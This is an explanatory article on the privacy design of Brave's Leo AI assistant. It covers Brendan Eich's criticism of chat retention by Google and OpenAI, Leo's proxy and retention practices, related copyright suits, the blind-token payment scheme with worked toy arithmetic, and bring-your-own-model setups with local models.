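# Brendan Eich and the Privacy Design of Brave's Leo AI Assistant

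## Eich's case against assistants that keep user data, and the launch of Leo

Leo is the AI assistant in the Brave web browser. Users can open it in a panel beside a webpage or type a question into the address bar, and a large language model (a program that reads text and generates an answer) replies. Brave Software, the browser's San Francisco developer, released Leo to desktop users in November 2023 and says it keeps no record of what people ask. How far that claim can be trusted depends on who can read a question on its way to the model, and on how many of the company's assurances outsiders can check.

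Brendan Eich runs Brave. In the mid-1990s he created JavaScript, the programming language that makes webpages interactive, and he later co-founded Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. He worked on Mozilla projects for 11 years, according to Blockworks' *Brave CEO*. In 2015 he co-founded Brave with Brian Bondy, a programmer who had become known for his work at Mozilla and is now Brave's chief technology officer.

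### What an assistant in the browser receives

An assistant in a browser receives more text than the few words typed into a search engine. It receives the prompt, which is the text the user sends to the model, and often the page context, which is the text of the open webpage or document. In *Introducing Leo*, an episode of Brave's podcast from around the time of the launch, Bondy explained that Brave wanted a model that could discuss whatever the user was reading, rather than a second ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, added to a browser. Someone reading an article on running, for example, could ask what the author meant by VO2 max without leaving the page. For a YouTube video, Leo fetches the transcript and its timestamps. Bondy hoped to also give the model the page's images, links and accessibility data, reasoning that having more of the page would improve its answers.

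That reasoning is sound, but it also creates the privacy problem. The open page may be a lab result, a bank statement or somebody else's email. If the assistant uses a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, the page leaves the user's machine even if the user types none of it. The issue is then retention, or whether anyone keeps the prompt or the answer on a server after delivering the answer. A local model avoids this issue because it runs on the user's own computer. Bondy said on the podcast that ordinary desktop machines could already run many local models, and he named data privacy as their real advantage, but Leo launched with hosted models only.

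*Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) is an audit of the ten most popular AI assistants offered as browser extensions. The researchers recorded each assistant's network traffic and used test prompts to check whether it had profiled its user. Most of the ten relied on company servers, which they could contact without any action by the user. The traffic included page content, often the full code of the page and sometimes what the user had typed into a form. Some assistants passed prompts and identifiers to outside trackers such as Google Analytics, and several inferred traits such as age, gender or income and adjusted their answers to fit. Leo was not among the ten because it is built into the browser. The audit therefore supports the general concern about assistants that read web pages, but it is not evidence for or against Brave.

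### The launch

Brave first added Leo to Brave Nightly, the test version of its browser, in August 2023. Leo began as a tool for summarizing long articles, and tens of thousands of people tried the preview. On 2 November 2023, Brave released Leo to all desktop users in version 1.60, switching it on in phases over a few days, with Android and iOS to follow. The free tier ran Meta's Llama 2 model. For $15 a month, Leo Premium added Claude Instant, a fast model from the AI company Anthropic, higher usage limits, and priority at busy times. In the announcement, Brave promised to route requests through a proxy that hides the user's IP address, discard conversations once the model had answered, and not require an account.

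The announcement quotes Bondy, who spoke of "a need for a privacy-first solution", and Matt Bell, Anthropic's head of product research, but not Eich. Eich made his own case against other companies' assistants in interviews and conference appearances.

### Eich's argument

Eich discussed AI, privacy and surveillance capitalism (making money from records of people's behavior) before Leo's public release, in a July 2023 episode of the podcast Bubble Trouble, *Navigating the AI Hype* (2023). He was more pointed in the spring of 2024, when he spoke to Cryptonews at Consensus, a cryptocurrency conference. Wolfson's *Brave Browser Founder Warns Against AI and Google Search Model* reports that part of his complaint was about quality. He said Google Search had become an "answer engine" whose summaries carried no footnotes, so users had to take them on faith, like the word of an oracle.

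Eich said he believed the terms for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, let the company log prompts for three years. He gave a figure of 30 days for OpenAI. He said the companies might not be mining the data, and might not train models on it right away, "but you don't know", so anyone with a sensitive question has to think twice. He said Brave's models do not log user data. Over time, he wanted users to have "strong privacy guarantees through cryptography" and control over where their data goes.

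Eich's two arguments are not equally good. The one about retention periods rests on company policies, which anyone can look up and the companies can change. The second, "You don't know," is more fundamental, but it applies to every company that runs a hosted model, including Brave. Leo users in 2024 could not inspect Brave's servers, just as Gemini users could not inspect Google's. Eich seems to acknowledge this in his remark about cryptography, where he described the guarantee as a goal to reach over time. The first version of Leo had not reached it.

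At the Permissionless conference in June 2025, Eich said Brave was in a "metaphysical rebellion against the big tech surveillance powers" that had grown up on JavaScript, the language he invented. He was talking about advertising, though the remark is often used as a slogan for Brave's approach to AI. He said that cookies were created to keep people logged in and that nobody in the mid-1990s thought hard enough about what else they could do. Cookies came to be used to track people from site to site, and JavaScript, he said, was "fuel on that fire". He proposed an advertising system inside the browser that would rely on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. On AI, Blockworks quoted him telling programmers that the models were not about to surpass human intelligence and that programmers should keep writing and reading code.

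Still, a chat history is like a cookie in that it exists for the user's convenience but leaves a record that somebody can later use for another purpose. Eich returned to the cryptographic goal in a Brave post he co-wrote in 2025.

### How the retention figures hold up

Eich's three-year figure for Google was right for only a minority of chats. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024), in the version dated 30 April, about a month before the interview, Google stored an adult's chats for 18 months by default, and users could change that to 3 or 36 months. Google gave a random sample of chats to human reviewers after separating them from users' accounts, and kept these for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. If a user switched off the activity setting, Google kept their chats for 72 hours and promised not to send future chats to reviewers or use them to improve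 its models, unless the user submitted feedback.

Google's retention periods have hardly changed since. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), as of August, the default is still 18 months (with a new option to keep chats indefinitely), reviewed chats are still kept for up to three years, and the 72-hour period now also applies to "temporary chats", which Google does not use for training. However, Google has narrowed one assurance and now states that human reviewers may help with temporary chats, and with chats held while the setting is off, to protect Google, its users or the public. It also lists the page context and web address from its Chrome browser among the data it may collect. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, which is similar to Eich's advice to think twice.

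With OpenAI, Eich erred in the other direction, understating how long it keeps chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account indefinitely unless the user deletes it. The company then allows itself 30 days to erase it. Eich's figure does fit temporary chats, which OpenAI does not train on but can keep a copy of for up to 30 days for safety reasons, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI had set the same limit in April 2023 for chats held with the history switched off, so in mid-2024 Eich was describing an option that users had to choose. Users who want to keep their history can separately opt out of training through a setting that OpenAI describes in *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

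Eich was too harsh on Google and too lenient on OpenAI, and he didn't mention either company's opt-outs. On paper, users can know much more about what happens to their prompts than he acknowledged, but they can't confirm it. In 2025, a court gave them another reason for caution.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because the logs might contain evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit against the company. Chats that users had deleted and expected to be gone within a month stayed on OpenAI's servers. The requirement to preserve new material ended in September 2025. In its public response to the order, OpenAI restated its policy of removing deleted chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*,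 concluded that clearing one's history had become "purely a cosmetic change" and was unsure whether the order also covered temporary chats.

OpenAI had promised to delete users' conversations and, as far as anyone knows, meant it, but a judge ordered it to keep them. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their prompts, since there was nothing to preserve. This favors Leo's design, because a company that discards conversations immediately has little to hand over. But the protection is only partial, because a company whose servers can read the text can start keeping it, either by choice or on someone else's orders.

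### Brave's own business in data and advertising

Brave also makes money from data and advertising, and its opponents have contrasted this with its marketing. In February 2025 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, sent Brave a cease-and-desist letter. Reuters quoted News Corp's accusation that Brave claims to fight Big Tech's privacy abuses while selling "purloined content" to some of the same companies (Stempel, 2025).

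Brave runs its own search engine, which uses an automated crawler to copy webpages, including newspaper articles, into an index. It sells other companies access to that index through its Search API, which returns page text for $5 per 1,000 searches. On 2 November 2026 the New York Times sued Brave over this in federal court in Manhattan, and the companies behind the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed a parallel suit the same day. *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the five counts in both civil complaints: direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement, circumvention of paywalls, and unjust enrichment, because Brave allegedly blocks the papers' advertisements while selling its own. *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the publishers say the practice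 threatens their income from subscriptions, advertising and licensing.

Brave's index holds more than 30 billion pages copied from the web. The Times's articles are a small part of it; the paper claims rights in just over 10 million works. Its most striking evidence is a test in which Brave's Search API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words of one story. Both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers, though none of them is a defendant. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newspapers also cite a Brave blog post on Anthropic's use of the API to train Claude 2. Brave said the same when it announced Leo's release, a few lines after welcoming Claude Instant into the browser. Anthropic therefore both supplied a model for Leo and bought Brave's search data.

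Brave had not answered the complaints in court when Rijo wrote on 3 November, and it did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026). But its position is clear from earlier disputes. In a July 2023 statement quoted in Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026), the company asserted a right to "monetize and put terms of service on the output of its search engine". It answered News Corp's letter by suing first, asking a federal court in California to declare that it had infringed no copyright (Brave, *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment of Non-Infringement*, 2025). Brave argues that indexing pages and showing snippets and summaries of them is fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. News Corp countersued in July 2026, accusing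 Brave of "flagrant theft" (Stempel, 2026). In that filing, News Corp (2026) argued that Brave's snippets run to about 250 words, roughly five times the usual length, and that Brave sells them mainly to AI companies.

The five counts all concern publishers' data. None accuses Brave of selling what its users type into Leo or read in the browser, so the newspapers could win on every count without making Leo's promises about prompts any less credible technically. A reader may still trust a company less after learning how it treats publishers, and this matters more when a design relies heavily on trust in the company.

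The line between the two kinds of data blurs in places. Blockworks reported in 2025 that Brave was using data from its search engine to refine its AI, but did not specify whether this meant indexed pages or people's searches. When another company's chatbot consults Brave's index to answer a question, Brave receives some version of that question. Belfiore pointed out in *Brave vend son index aux IA* (October 2026) that the encryption Brave had just introduced for one of Leo's models protects only Leo's users, although the same index feeds other assistants.

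Brave has sold ads since its early days, and publishers have objected from the start. In April 2016 a newspaper trade association sent Brave a cease-and-desist letter over its plan to replace the ads on publishers' pages with its own. Poynter (2016) listed lawyers for the New York Times among the signatories. The unjust-enrichment count of 2026 rests on much the same grievance. Bondy had already floated the idea of ads in Leo on the 2023 podcast, suggesting that users who opted in might ask the model about a catalog of ads and get an honest opinion on whether a better product existed elsewhere.

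Brave's plan is now firmer. Jean-Paul Schmetz, who founded what became Brave Search, told the French site Clubic in November 2026 that the company intends to put ads in its AI assistant's answers soon. The headline of *Publicité Brave* (Belfiore, 2026) quotes his claim that Brave needs to know absolutely nothing about the user. OpenAI had brought ads to ChatGPT in February, while Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads. Schmetz's claim is plausible for choosing which ad to show, because software can match an ad to the words of a question without knowing who asked it. But advertisers usually pay by the view or the click, so Brave will have to count those somehow, and its users' privacy will depend on what it records in doing so.

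## What happens to a question sent to Leo's hosted models

Suppose someone opens a blood-test report on a clinic's website and asks Leo to summarize the page. If they have never used Leo, the browser first asks them to opt in and, according to Brave, sends nothing until they agree. It then sends the prompt, the conversation so far, and the page context with any text they have highlighted. Here the page context is the whole report, quite possibly including the patient's name and date of birth.

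Brave says in its privacy notice that Leo sometimes turns a general question into search queries and sends them to Brave Search, so a question about a low iron reading, for example, may reach a second Brave service. If the user asks Leo to organize their tabs, the browser sends the title and address of every open tab outside private windows.

### Who sees the address and who reads the text

Ordinary web encryption hides the text from the user's internet provider on its way to Brave, but the provider can still see that the computer is contacting Brave. The request arrives at a reverse proxy, a server that removes the sender's IP address and passes the request on. The proxy must have access to the address to send the answer back. The servers behind it get the text without the address, and the model's host must be able to read that text to summarize it.

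At launch, Brave said it "cannot associate the user request with their IP address". "Does not" would be more accurate. In November 2023 a subscriber recorded the browser's traffic while trying to find out why Leo had stopped working. Tritonio (2023), in *Leo Premium suddenly stopped working*, found that the requests went to an address under brave.com, which replied that the chosen model was for premium users only. A server at that address, or one just behind it, was therefore reading at least part of each request. Brave appears to control both the machine that sees the address and the machines that read the text. The proxy keeps an outside model host from learning where a question came from, but it is much weaker protection against Brave itself, which could change the setup. (The encryption Brave added later, which hides the text from the company, is a separate mechanism.)

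Removing the IP address does little to hide whose blood test it is, because the lab report names the patient, while an IP address usually points to a household or an office. Typing only the numbers into a new chat reveals far less than asking for a summary of the page.

### How long the servers keep it

Brave has changed both its model hosts and its account of what they keep.

| Period | Models | Host | Retention, according to Brave |
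|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (test version) | Llama 2 | Brave | Discarded when the chat closes |
| From November 2023 | Llama 2, later other open-weight models | Brave | Discarded once the model has answered |
| November 2023 to mid-2025 | Claude | Anthropic | At first none; from early 2024, 30 days |
| From mid-2025 | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Brave, on Amazon's cloud | Dropped when the session ends |
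| From mid-2025 | Claude, DeepSeek | Amazon Bedrock | Dropped when the session ends |

Open-weight models have public trained parameters, so anyone can run them. In August 2023, Brave (2023) described Leo as using no third-party AI services. That changed when Leo Premium began offering Claude, but the launch post promised that no outside model provider would retain personal data.

A few months later, a user of a privacy forum posted two versions of Leo's FAQ in the thread *LEO AI in Brave for Android*. In the version of 26 February 2024, Brave stated that closing a chat erased all record of it. In the newer one, Brave added that Anthropic would process any prompt sent to its models for 30 days and then delete it. The poster complained that "we can't check the FAQ every time". According to a quotation in another thread, *Will Leo remember me after I've deleted "Chat history"?*, Brave stated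 more plainly on its main Leo page that Anthropic would "retain these conversations" for 30 days.

The launch promise was probably wrong for anyone who used Claude on a page containing personal data, such as the blood test. Brave's 2025 post *Leo’s New Automatic Mode* attributes the 30 days to Anthropic's standard terms for customers who reach its models through software, so the rule had probably applied from the start. Brave could argue that Anthropic held no personal data because the text had no IP address or account attached, but the text of a blood test is itself personal, and Brave now acknowledges in its privacy notice that page contents "may contain personal data". Brave took nearly four months, possibly longer, to correct the promise.

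Brave ended the 30-day rule by moving Claude to Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that runs other companies' models. Brave's help page *What are the differences between Leo's AI Models?* announced the change in a note dated 30 June 2025. The change came along with Automatic mode, in which Leo picks the model for the user. Under the old arrangement, Leo could have sent a prompt to the one host that kept prompts for a month, even if the user hadn't chosen that host. A user raised this worry on Brave's forum, in *Leo AI automatic AI model selection*, and someone apparently on Brave's staff replied that even prompts routed to Claude no longer went to Anthropic.

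On the same help page, Brave describes the models as "managed and operated exclusively by Brave". This somewhat overstates Brave's role, because the system runs on Amazon's computers. Brave explains more precisely in the Automatic mode post that it runs the free tier's open-weight models in its own AWS environment and uses Bedrock for Claude and DeepSeek. GitHub, which also offers Claude through Bedrock, relays Amazon's commitments that Bedrock does not store or log prompts and answers, train AWS models on them, or give them to third parties. Brave's account is consistent with those commitments, but a Leo user still has to trust Amazon as well as Brave.

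Brave is also inconsistent about when it deletes the data. In the 2025 post, it says both that the data disappears once the model has answered and that its servers drop it when the session ends. In the privacy notice, as of August 2026, Brave says it discards chats "soon after" they finish and may cache large prompts for some minutes to improve performance. Processing a long document takes substantial computation, and a temporary copy can avoid repeating that work for a follow-up question. The safest reading is therefore that Leo's hosted models retain data for minutes, far less time than Google or OpenAI.

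Feedback is a much bigger exception. If the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon under an answer, the browser sends Brave the full text of the conversation, along with the rating, the language, the model and whether the user has a Premium subscription. Brave keeps all this for a year, so a thumbs-down on a bad summary of a blood test can preserve a record that would otherwise have lasted minutes.

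Brave also collects statistics on what people use Leo for. It extracts the broad category of a query, its language and the model used, then uses two systems, STAR and Nebula, to combine this data across users. STAR reveals a value only when enough people have reported the same one. For example, Brave might learn what share of users ask for creative writing without learning who they are or what they wrote.

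Outsiders can record what the browser sends, as Tritonio did, and read the browser's code, which Brave publishes. But they can't tell from either whether a server in an Amazon data center has erased a prompt. An independent audit could give some assurance. Brave advertises independent audits of the software and infrastructure behind its VPN, which is a separate service from Leo.

### Chat history on the device

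Leo nevertheless has a chat history, which the browser encrypts and stores on the user's own device. In an early FAQ, quoted in the forum thread *OK. I enabled the Brave AI chat flag*, Brave told users that they could not review past conversations because it did not store them. The test version already had a hidden setting for local chat history, and Brave has since released the feature.

The servers don't need to keep a copy of the conversation because the browser sends it again with each new prompt. If the user asks "is that level dangerous?" after the summary, the browser sends that question along with the earlier exchange, and the model processes all of it again. If someone reopens last month's chat about the blood test and adds a question, the browser sends the old conversation back to the servers, even though they deleted it last month. Successive requests in a conversation are also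 easy to connect by their repeated text, whatever the proxy does with the address.

Storing chat history locally moves some of the risk to the device. Encryption should help if a thief copies the files, but it will not stop a relative from reading the chats on an unlocked computer. Users can clear Leo's data or switch the history off. Clearing their browsing history also removes the page content attached to their chats. Private windows keep no chat history.

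The browser deletes a temporary chat when the user closes it. In *Building Browser AI*, Brave's 2025 roadmap for Leo, McAlister presents this as a choice about local storage, and it doesn't change what the servers receive. Temporary chats in ChatGPT, by contrast, change how long OpenAI keeps its copy. Leo's version helps users who are worried about other people in the house, but not those worried about Brave or Amazon.

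### Paying without a name

The free version of Leo needs no account, so Brave has no email address or username to attach to a prompt. Leo Premium is harder to keep anonymous because Brave has to check that the person has paid, and an ordinary login would link every request to a customer. Brave instead issues unlinkable tokens, which prove that someone has paid without showing which customer received them. The IETF, which writes internet standards, defines an unlinkable token as one that nobody can link to the exchange in which the server issued it.

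Leo's tokens very probably use a protocol called Privacy Pass, though this is an inference because Brave's privacy notice does not name the scheme. In its 2026 announcement of Origin, a paid version of the browser without extras such as Leo, Brave says its subscription credentials use "a blind token protocol based on Privacy Pass". *Unlock Brave Origin Without Paying* (2026), an anonymous analysis of the browser's code, identifies the software library involved and reports that Brave's VPN uses the same type of credential. Leo seems to share this system, because the engineer who investigated Tritonio's problem asked for the contents of the browser's "SKUs" store, where Origin's credentials are stored, and another subscriber, in *Generic Network Error during Leo submission*, traced a fault to an "Invalid or missing SKU credential".

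The protocol was first designed to reduce how often people had to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Pass*, noted that the network company Cloudflare challenged 17% of requests from users of Tor, an anonymity network, compared with about 1% of all its traffic. Their protocol let a person who had solved one puzzle collect a batch of anonymous tokens and use them to skip later puzzles. In Brave's version, users get tokens by paying instead of solving a puzzle.

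*Crate challenge_bypass_ristretto*, the documentation for Brave's library, sets out the steps:

1. The browser picks a random value t and hashes it, which means running it through a fixed scrambling function. The result, T, is an element of a mathematical group.
2. The browser picks a secret random exponent r and sends the server P = T^r. This is the blinded token.
3. The server applies its own secret exponent k and returns Q = P^k, together with a proof that it used its normal k.
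4. The browser undoes the blinding by computing W = Q^(1/r), which equals T^k. It now holds the server's signature on T, although the server has never seen T.
5. To spend the token, the browser derives a key from t and W, uses that key to compute a short code for the request, and sends t and the code. The server hashes t, applies k, derives the same key and checks the code. If the code is right and t is not on its list of spent tokens, the server accepts the request and adds t to the list.

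The trick is easier to see with small numbers. This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, and the group of eleven numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. Multiplying any two of them modulo 23 gives a member of the group, and powers repeat every 11 exponents.

Suppose the browser's value hashes to 3 and its blinding exponent is 4. The browser computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12. The server's secret exponent is 7, and 12^7 leaves 16, so it returns 16. The browser can cancel the 4 with the exponent 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is one more than 11. It computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 2. The server would have got the same result by signing 3 directly, because 3^7 = 2,187 also leaves 2.

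When the user later spends the token, the server hashes t to 3 and computes the 2 itself, which confirms that the token is genuine. To find the customer, it would have to match 3 with the 12 in its records. But a token that hashed to 2 would also have produced 12 with a blinding exponent of 10, as would one that hashed to 4 with an exponent of 5. Every number in the group except 1 turns into 12 under exactly one exponent from 1 to 10. Because the browser chose its exponent at random, the server cannot determine from the 12 which number was blinded, and the same holds for every other customer's entry. More computing power would not help, because the records don't contain the information. The toy version does not protect the server's secret, which anyone could find by trying ten exponents, but the real group has about 2^252 elements, too many to search.

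Leo's tokens come in batches, each valid for a set period. The engineer told Tritonio that he had used up his premium tokens for the current period and that a new batch would become valid in about an hour. Brave can therefore cap heavy use by limiting the number of tokens it issues, without counting each customer's prompts.

### How the tokens could still give someone away

The mathematics covers only the token itself. According to the library's documentation, the guarantee holds only if the user's software prevents other markers, such as IP addresses, from linking a token's issue to its use. A subscriber may well collect and spend tokens from the same home connection. Leo's payment privacy therefore depends on the reverse proxy, which Brave runs or at least controls.

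Timing could also help identify a user. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that when a website asks for a fresh token, the issuer and the website might link the token's issuance to its use by comparing times. The danger is greater if one company plays both roles, as Brave does. Cloudflare does too, but it handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, so each user is hard to single out. Leo weakens the link by fetching tokens in batches ahead of time, but it surely has far fewer paying users. If only one subscriber collects tokens at three in the morning and a premium prompt arrives a minute later, Brave could make a good guess at who sent it. Least Authority's *ZKAPs Whitepaper* (2021), which describes payment tokens built on Brave's library, gives the same warning about metadata and services with few users.

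The server could also identify a customer by signing their tokens with a different secret exponent. Suppose it uses 8 for that customer and 7 for everyone else. When a token that hashes to 3 comes back, the server can compute both 3^7, which leaves 2, and 3^8, which leaves 6. If 6 makes the code match, the token belongs to that customer. Davidson and colleagues explain that the proof in step 3 is there to prevent this.

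In the toy group, the server publishes 13, the remainder of 2^7, as its public key. It must then prove that it used the same exponent to turn 12 into 16, without revealing that the exponent is 7. It picks a random number, say 5, and computes 2^5 and 12^5, which leave 9 and 18. It hashes 9 and 18 together with 2, 13, 12 and 16 to get a challenge, say 3. Its response is 5 − 3 × 7 = −16, which is equivalent to 6 because exponents repeat every 11. The browser receives the challenge 3 and the response 6, computes 2^6 × 13^3 and 12^6 × 16^3, gets 9 and 18 back, and checks that the hash is again 3. In a group of realistic size, a server that had used a different exponent would have almost no chance of passing.

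This protects the user only if everyone has the same public key. The library's documentation therefore requires the browser to check the proof against a key the server committed to beforehand, rather than one unique to the user. But according to *Unlock Brave Origin Without Paying*, Brave's browser takes the public key from the same server response as the signed tokens and never compares it with a known list. If Leo uses this code, Brave could give one subscriber a unique key, and that subscriber's browser would accept it. There is no sign that Brave has done this, and subscribers could detect it by comparing their keys. The library also carries a warning that it "has not been audited". As a simple fix, the analysis proposes building Brave's genuine public keys into the browser and having it reject any others.

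## Choosing a model and connecting one's own

Leo users can also choose which model processes the blood test. Brave said testers of the 2023 preview requested more models more often than anything else, so it added Claude Instant. In the launch announcement, Bondy promised "personalized AI assistance". Brave has since replaced both launch models and most of their successors.

| Period | Default in the free tier | Other models |
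|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Llama 2 13B | Claude Instant (Premium) |
| From January 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama, Claude |
| Fall 2024 to mid-2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral, Qwen 14B, Claude 3.5 and later 3.7 |
| From mid-2025 | Automatic selection | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B, Claude Haiku 3.5; in Premium, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 |
| Early 2026 | Automatic selection | GPT OSS 20B, Llama 4, Qwen 3 VL 30B; in Premium, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large |
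| Fall 2026 | Automatic selection | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.3 Flash and Qwen, going by users' posts |

The B stands for billions of parameters, so Llama 2 13B has 13 billion. The history of the defaults that Brave published in 2025 is wrong about the launch. It lists "Claude 2" versions of Haiku and Sonnet, names that Anthropic only introduced with Claude 3 in March 2024.

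Users can see the current models in Leo's menu, but Brave doesn't list individual changes to the selection. Its release notes for versions 1.98, 1.99 and 1.100, collected in Releasebot's *Brave Release Notes* (2026), describe the changes only as "Updated AI Chat models". In late October 2026, a user on Brave's forum asked whether Claude Haiku was gone.

### What the choice changes for privacy

Privacy in Leo depends far more on who hosts a model than on who developed it. Meta learns nothing from a question put to Llama in Leo, because a model is a file of numbers and Brave runs its own copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, likewise learns nothing from questions put to its models, which Amazon runs for Brave.

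Nightly has included models that Brave does not run itself, although the company's help page says it runs every Leo model. In *Premium membership*, a forum thread about connection errors, a Brave employee said the company did not host GLM-5, a model it was testing. A user asked whether the help page was out of date. "Technically yeah it goes against that", the employee replied, adding that Brave would update the page if it released the model generally. In another thread, *GLM 5.1 with TEE*, Brave's staff confirmed that an outside company was running the models Brave was testing in encrypted hardware. In October 2026, Brave announced an encrypted mode for GLM 5.3 Flash, a later model in the series.

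The choice of model also affects what outsiders can inspect. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for errors or bias, which they cannot do with Claude. Mistral AI's *Brave* (2026) cites openness and performance as reasons Brave picked Mixtral. Brave added a summarization model called Ocelot to Leo in version 1.89, according to its *Release Channel 1.89.132*. It has also posted the parameters of its own model, Ocelot-1-VL, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

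But publishing a model doesn't prove that a server is running it. In 2025 a forum user called Chris asked how often Brave updated Leo's models. Someone, evidently on Brave's staff, replied that after Llama 3.1 Brave had adopted a version modified by Snowflake, a data company. Brave's public list showed only "Llama 3.1 8B". The difference was probably harmless, but someone testing Meta's original would not have been testing the model Leo used.

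### Bringing a model

Bring your own model (BYOM) lets users choose which model Leo uses and who hosts it. Leo sends prompts straight to that model, bypassing Brave's servers. Brave announced a test of BYOM in Nightly on 27 June 2024, in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Connect local LLMs to Brave's Leo AI with new BYOM feature*. The general release for desktop followed on 22 August, in version 1.69.

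Brave's *Bring Your Own Model (BYOM)* (2024) works through an example with Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them. The user installs Ollama and types one command to fetch Llama 3. Ollama then waits for requests at a local address, which the computer uses to reach itself. In Leo's settings, the user fills in four fields:

- **Label:** the name to show in Leo's menu.
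- **Model request name:** the name Ollama uses for the model, which has to match exactly.
- **Server endpoint:** the address where Ollama is waiting.
- **API key:** a password for software, which Ollama does not need.

The user then picks the new label from the menu and asks for a summary of the blood test. The browser puts the prompt and the page context into a format OpenAI devised for its own models and sends the request to the endpoint. Ollama runs the model and returns the answer. Any other program that accepts the format will work in place of Ollama.

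With a local model, the blood test stays on the laptop, and neither Brave nor Amazon receives it. The user still has to trust the program at the endpoint, because the browser can't detect whether that program sends the text elsewhere.

The user also has to trust Leo to use the model they selected. In October 2026 Brave updated Leo "to honor" the selection of BYOM models, according to Releasebot. This suggests that Leo had sometimes used a model other than the one selected. If that was a hosted model, text meant to stay on the laptop went to a server. Brave did not explain what had gone wrong or for how long. A cautious user can record the browser's traffic, as Tritonio did, to check that nothing is sent out when they ask a question.

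### Using a remote service

The endpoint can also be a company's server. To use an OpenAI model, for example, the user enters OpenAI's address and a key from their OpenAI account. The privacy is then very different, even though Leo looks much the same.

When a user connects Leo to OpenAI through Bring Your Own Model (BYOM), the browser contacts OpenAI directly. OpenAI receives the user's IP address, the full text of the prompt and the page, and a key that ties every request to one account. OpenAI's own retention rules apply. Leo's ordinary hosted models keep the IP address and the customer's identity from outside model hosts, so a user who chooses BYOM for privacy and connects it to OpenAI gets less privacy than those models provide.

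In 2024 Brave described the direct connection as giving the user "end-to-end control", which is true of a local model but misleading for a remote one. Brave's *How do I use the Bring Your Own Model (BYOM)*, however, warns that the proxy and retention policies do not cover third-party services, which may store conversations, train models on them or process them in other countries. Brave advises against sending health or financial details unless the user is comfortable with how the provider handles them.

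A remote endpoint still makes sense for some people. A company can run a model on its own server and have employees connect Leo to it, which keeps documents within the company even though they leave the laptop. Someone whose employer has a contract barring OpenAI from storing prompts may also prefer to rely on that contract rather than on Brave's promises.

### Fitting a model into a laptop

Brave says the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is a 4.7 GB download and runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so the full-size model would need 16 GB and would not fit. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, reduces that to 4 GB.

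Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round the parameters, which is called quantization. In a simple version, the software takes a small group of parameters, picks a scale for the group, and stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.05, the software stores 0.21, −0.07, 0.14 and −0.35 as 4, −1, 3 and −7, and the model later calculates with 0.20, −0.05, 0.15 and −0.35.

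The scale also takes up space. If 32 parameters share one 16-bit scale, each parameter takes up 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits, and the whole model comes to 4.5 GB. The other 0.2 GB of the 4.7 GB is probably there because a few parts of the model are more sensitive to rounding and are stored with more bits.

The model also needs working memory for the text. Llama 3 8B stores about 128 KB of intermediate results for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A conversation that fills its limit of 8,192 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 English words, adds about 1 GB. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, that leaves about 2 GB for the operating system and the browser, so 8 GB is a bare minimum.

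The same arithmetic works for newer models. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch May 2026* (2026) describes Gemma 4, then Google's latest open-weight family, which includes a version small enough for phones. A larger version has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion of them for any one token. This makes it fast for its size, but the computer must still hold all 26 billion in memory. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 14.6 GB, so a machine with 24 GB of memory would be a sensible choice. In *Use Brave Leo with a Local LLM for Maximum Privacy*, Balaskas (2026) connected Leo to a much smaller model, a 4-bit member of Alibaba's Qwen family with 0.8 billion parameters. It can read images as well as text and should need about half a gigabyte.

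GLM 5.3 Flash, the model with the encrypted mode, has 320 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 160 GB.

### What a local model costs the user

Local models usually give weaker answers than hosted ones, but how much weaker depends on the hosted model. In fall 2024, free users of Leo gave up very little by running a model locally. Brave had just replaced Mixtral as the free default with Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-sixth the size, saying this would improve the answers. The new default was no bigger than the Llama 3 model Brave was recommending for laptops. The gap has since widened, and by early 2026, according to Brave, free users could choose a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and Premium subscribers one with 480 billion.

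Rounding the parameters also makes a model more prone to errors. Brave's researchers measured this effect in 2024, running models on phones and small computers. Laskaridis reports in *MELTing Point* that they tested the compressed models on four sets of language questions and found more errors when fewer bits were used. The choice of model and its size mattered more than the compression.

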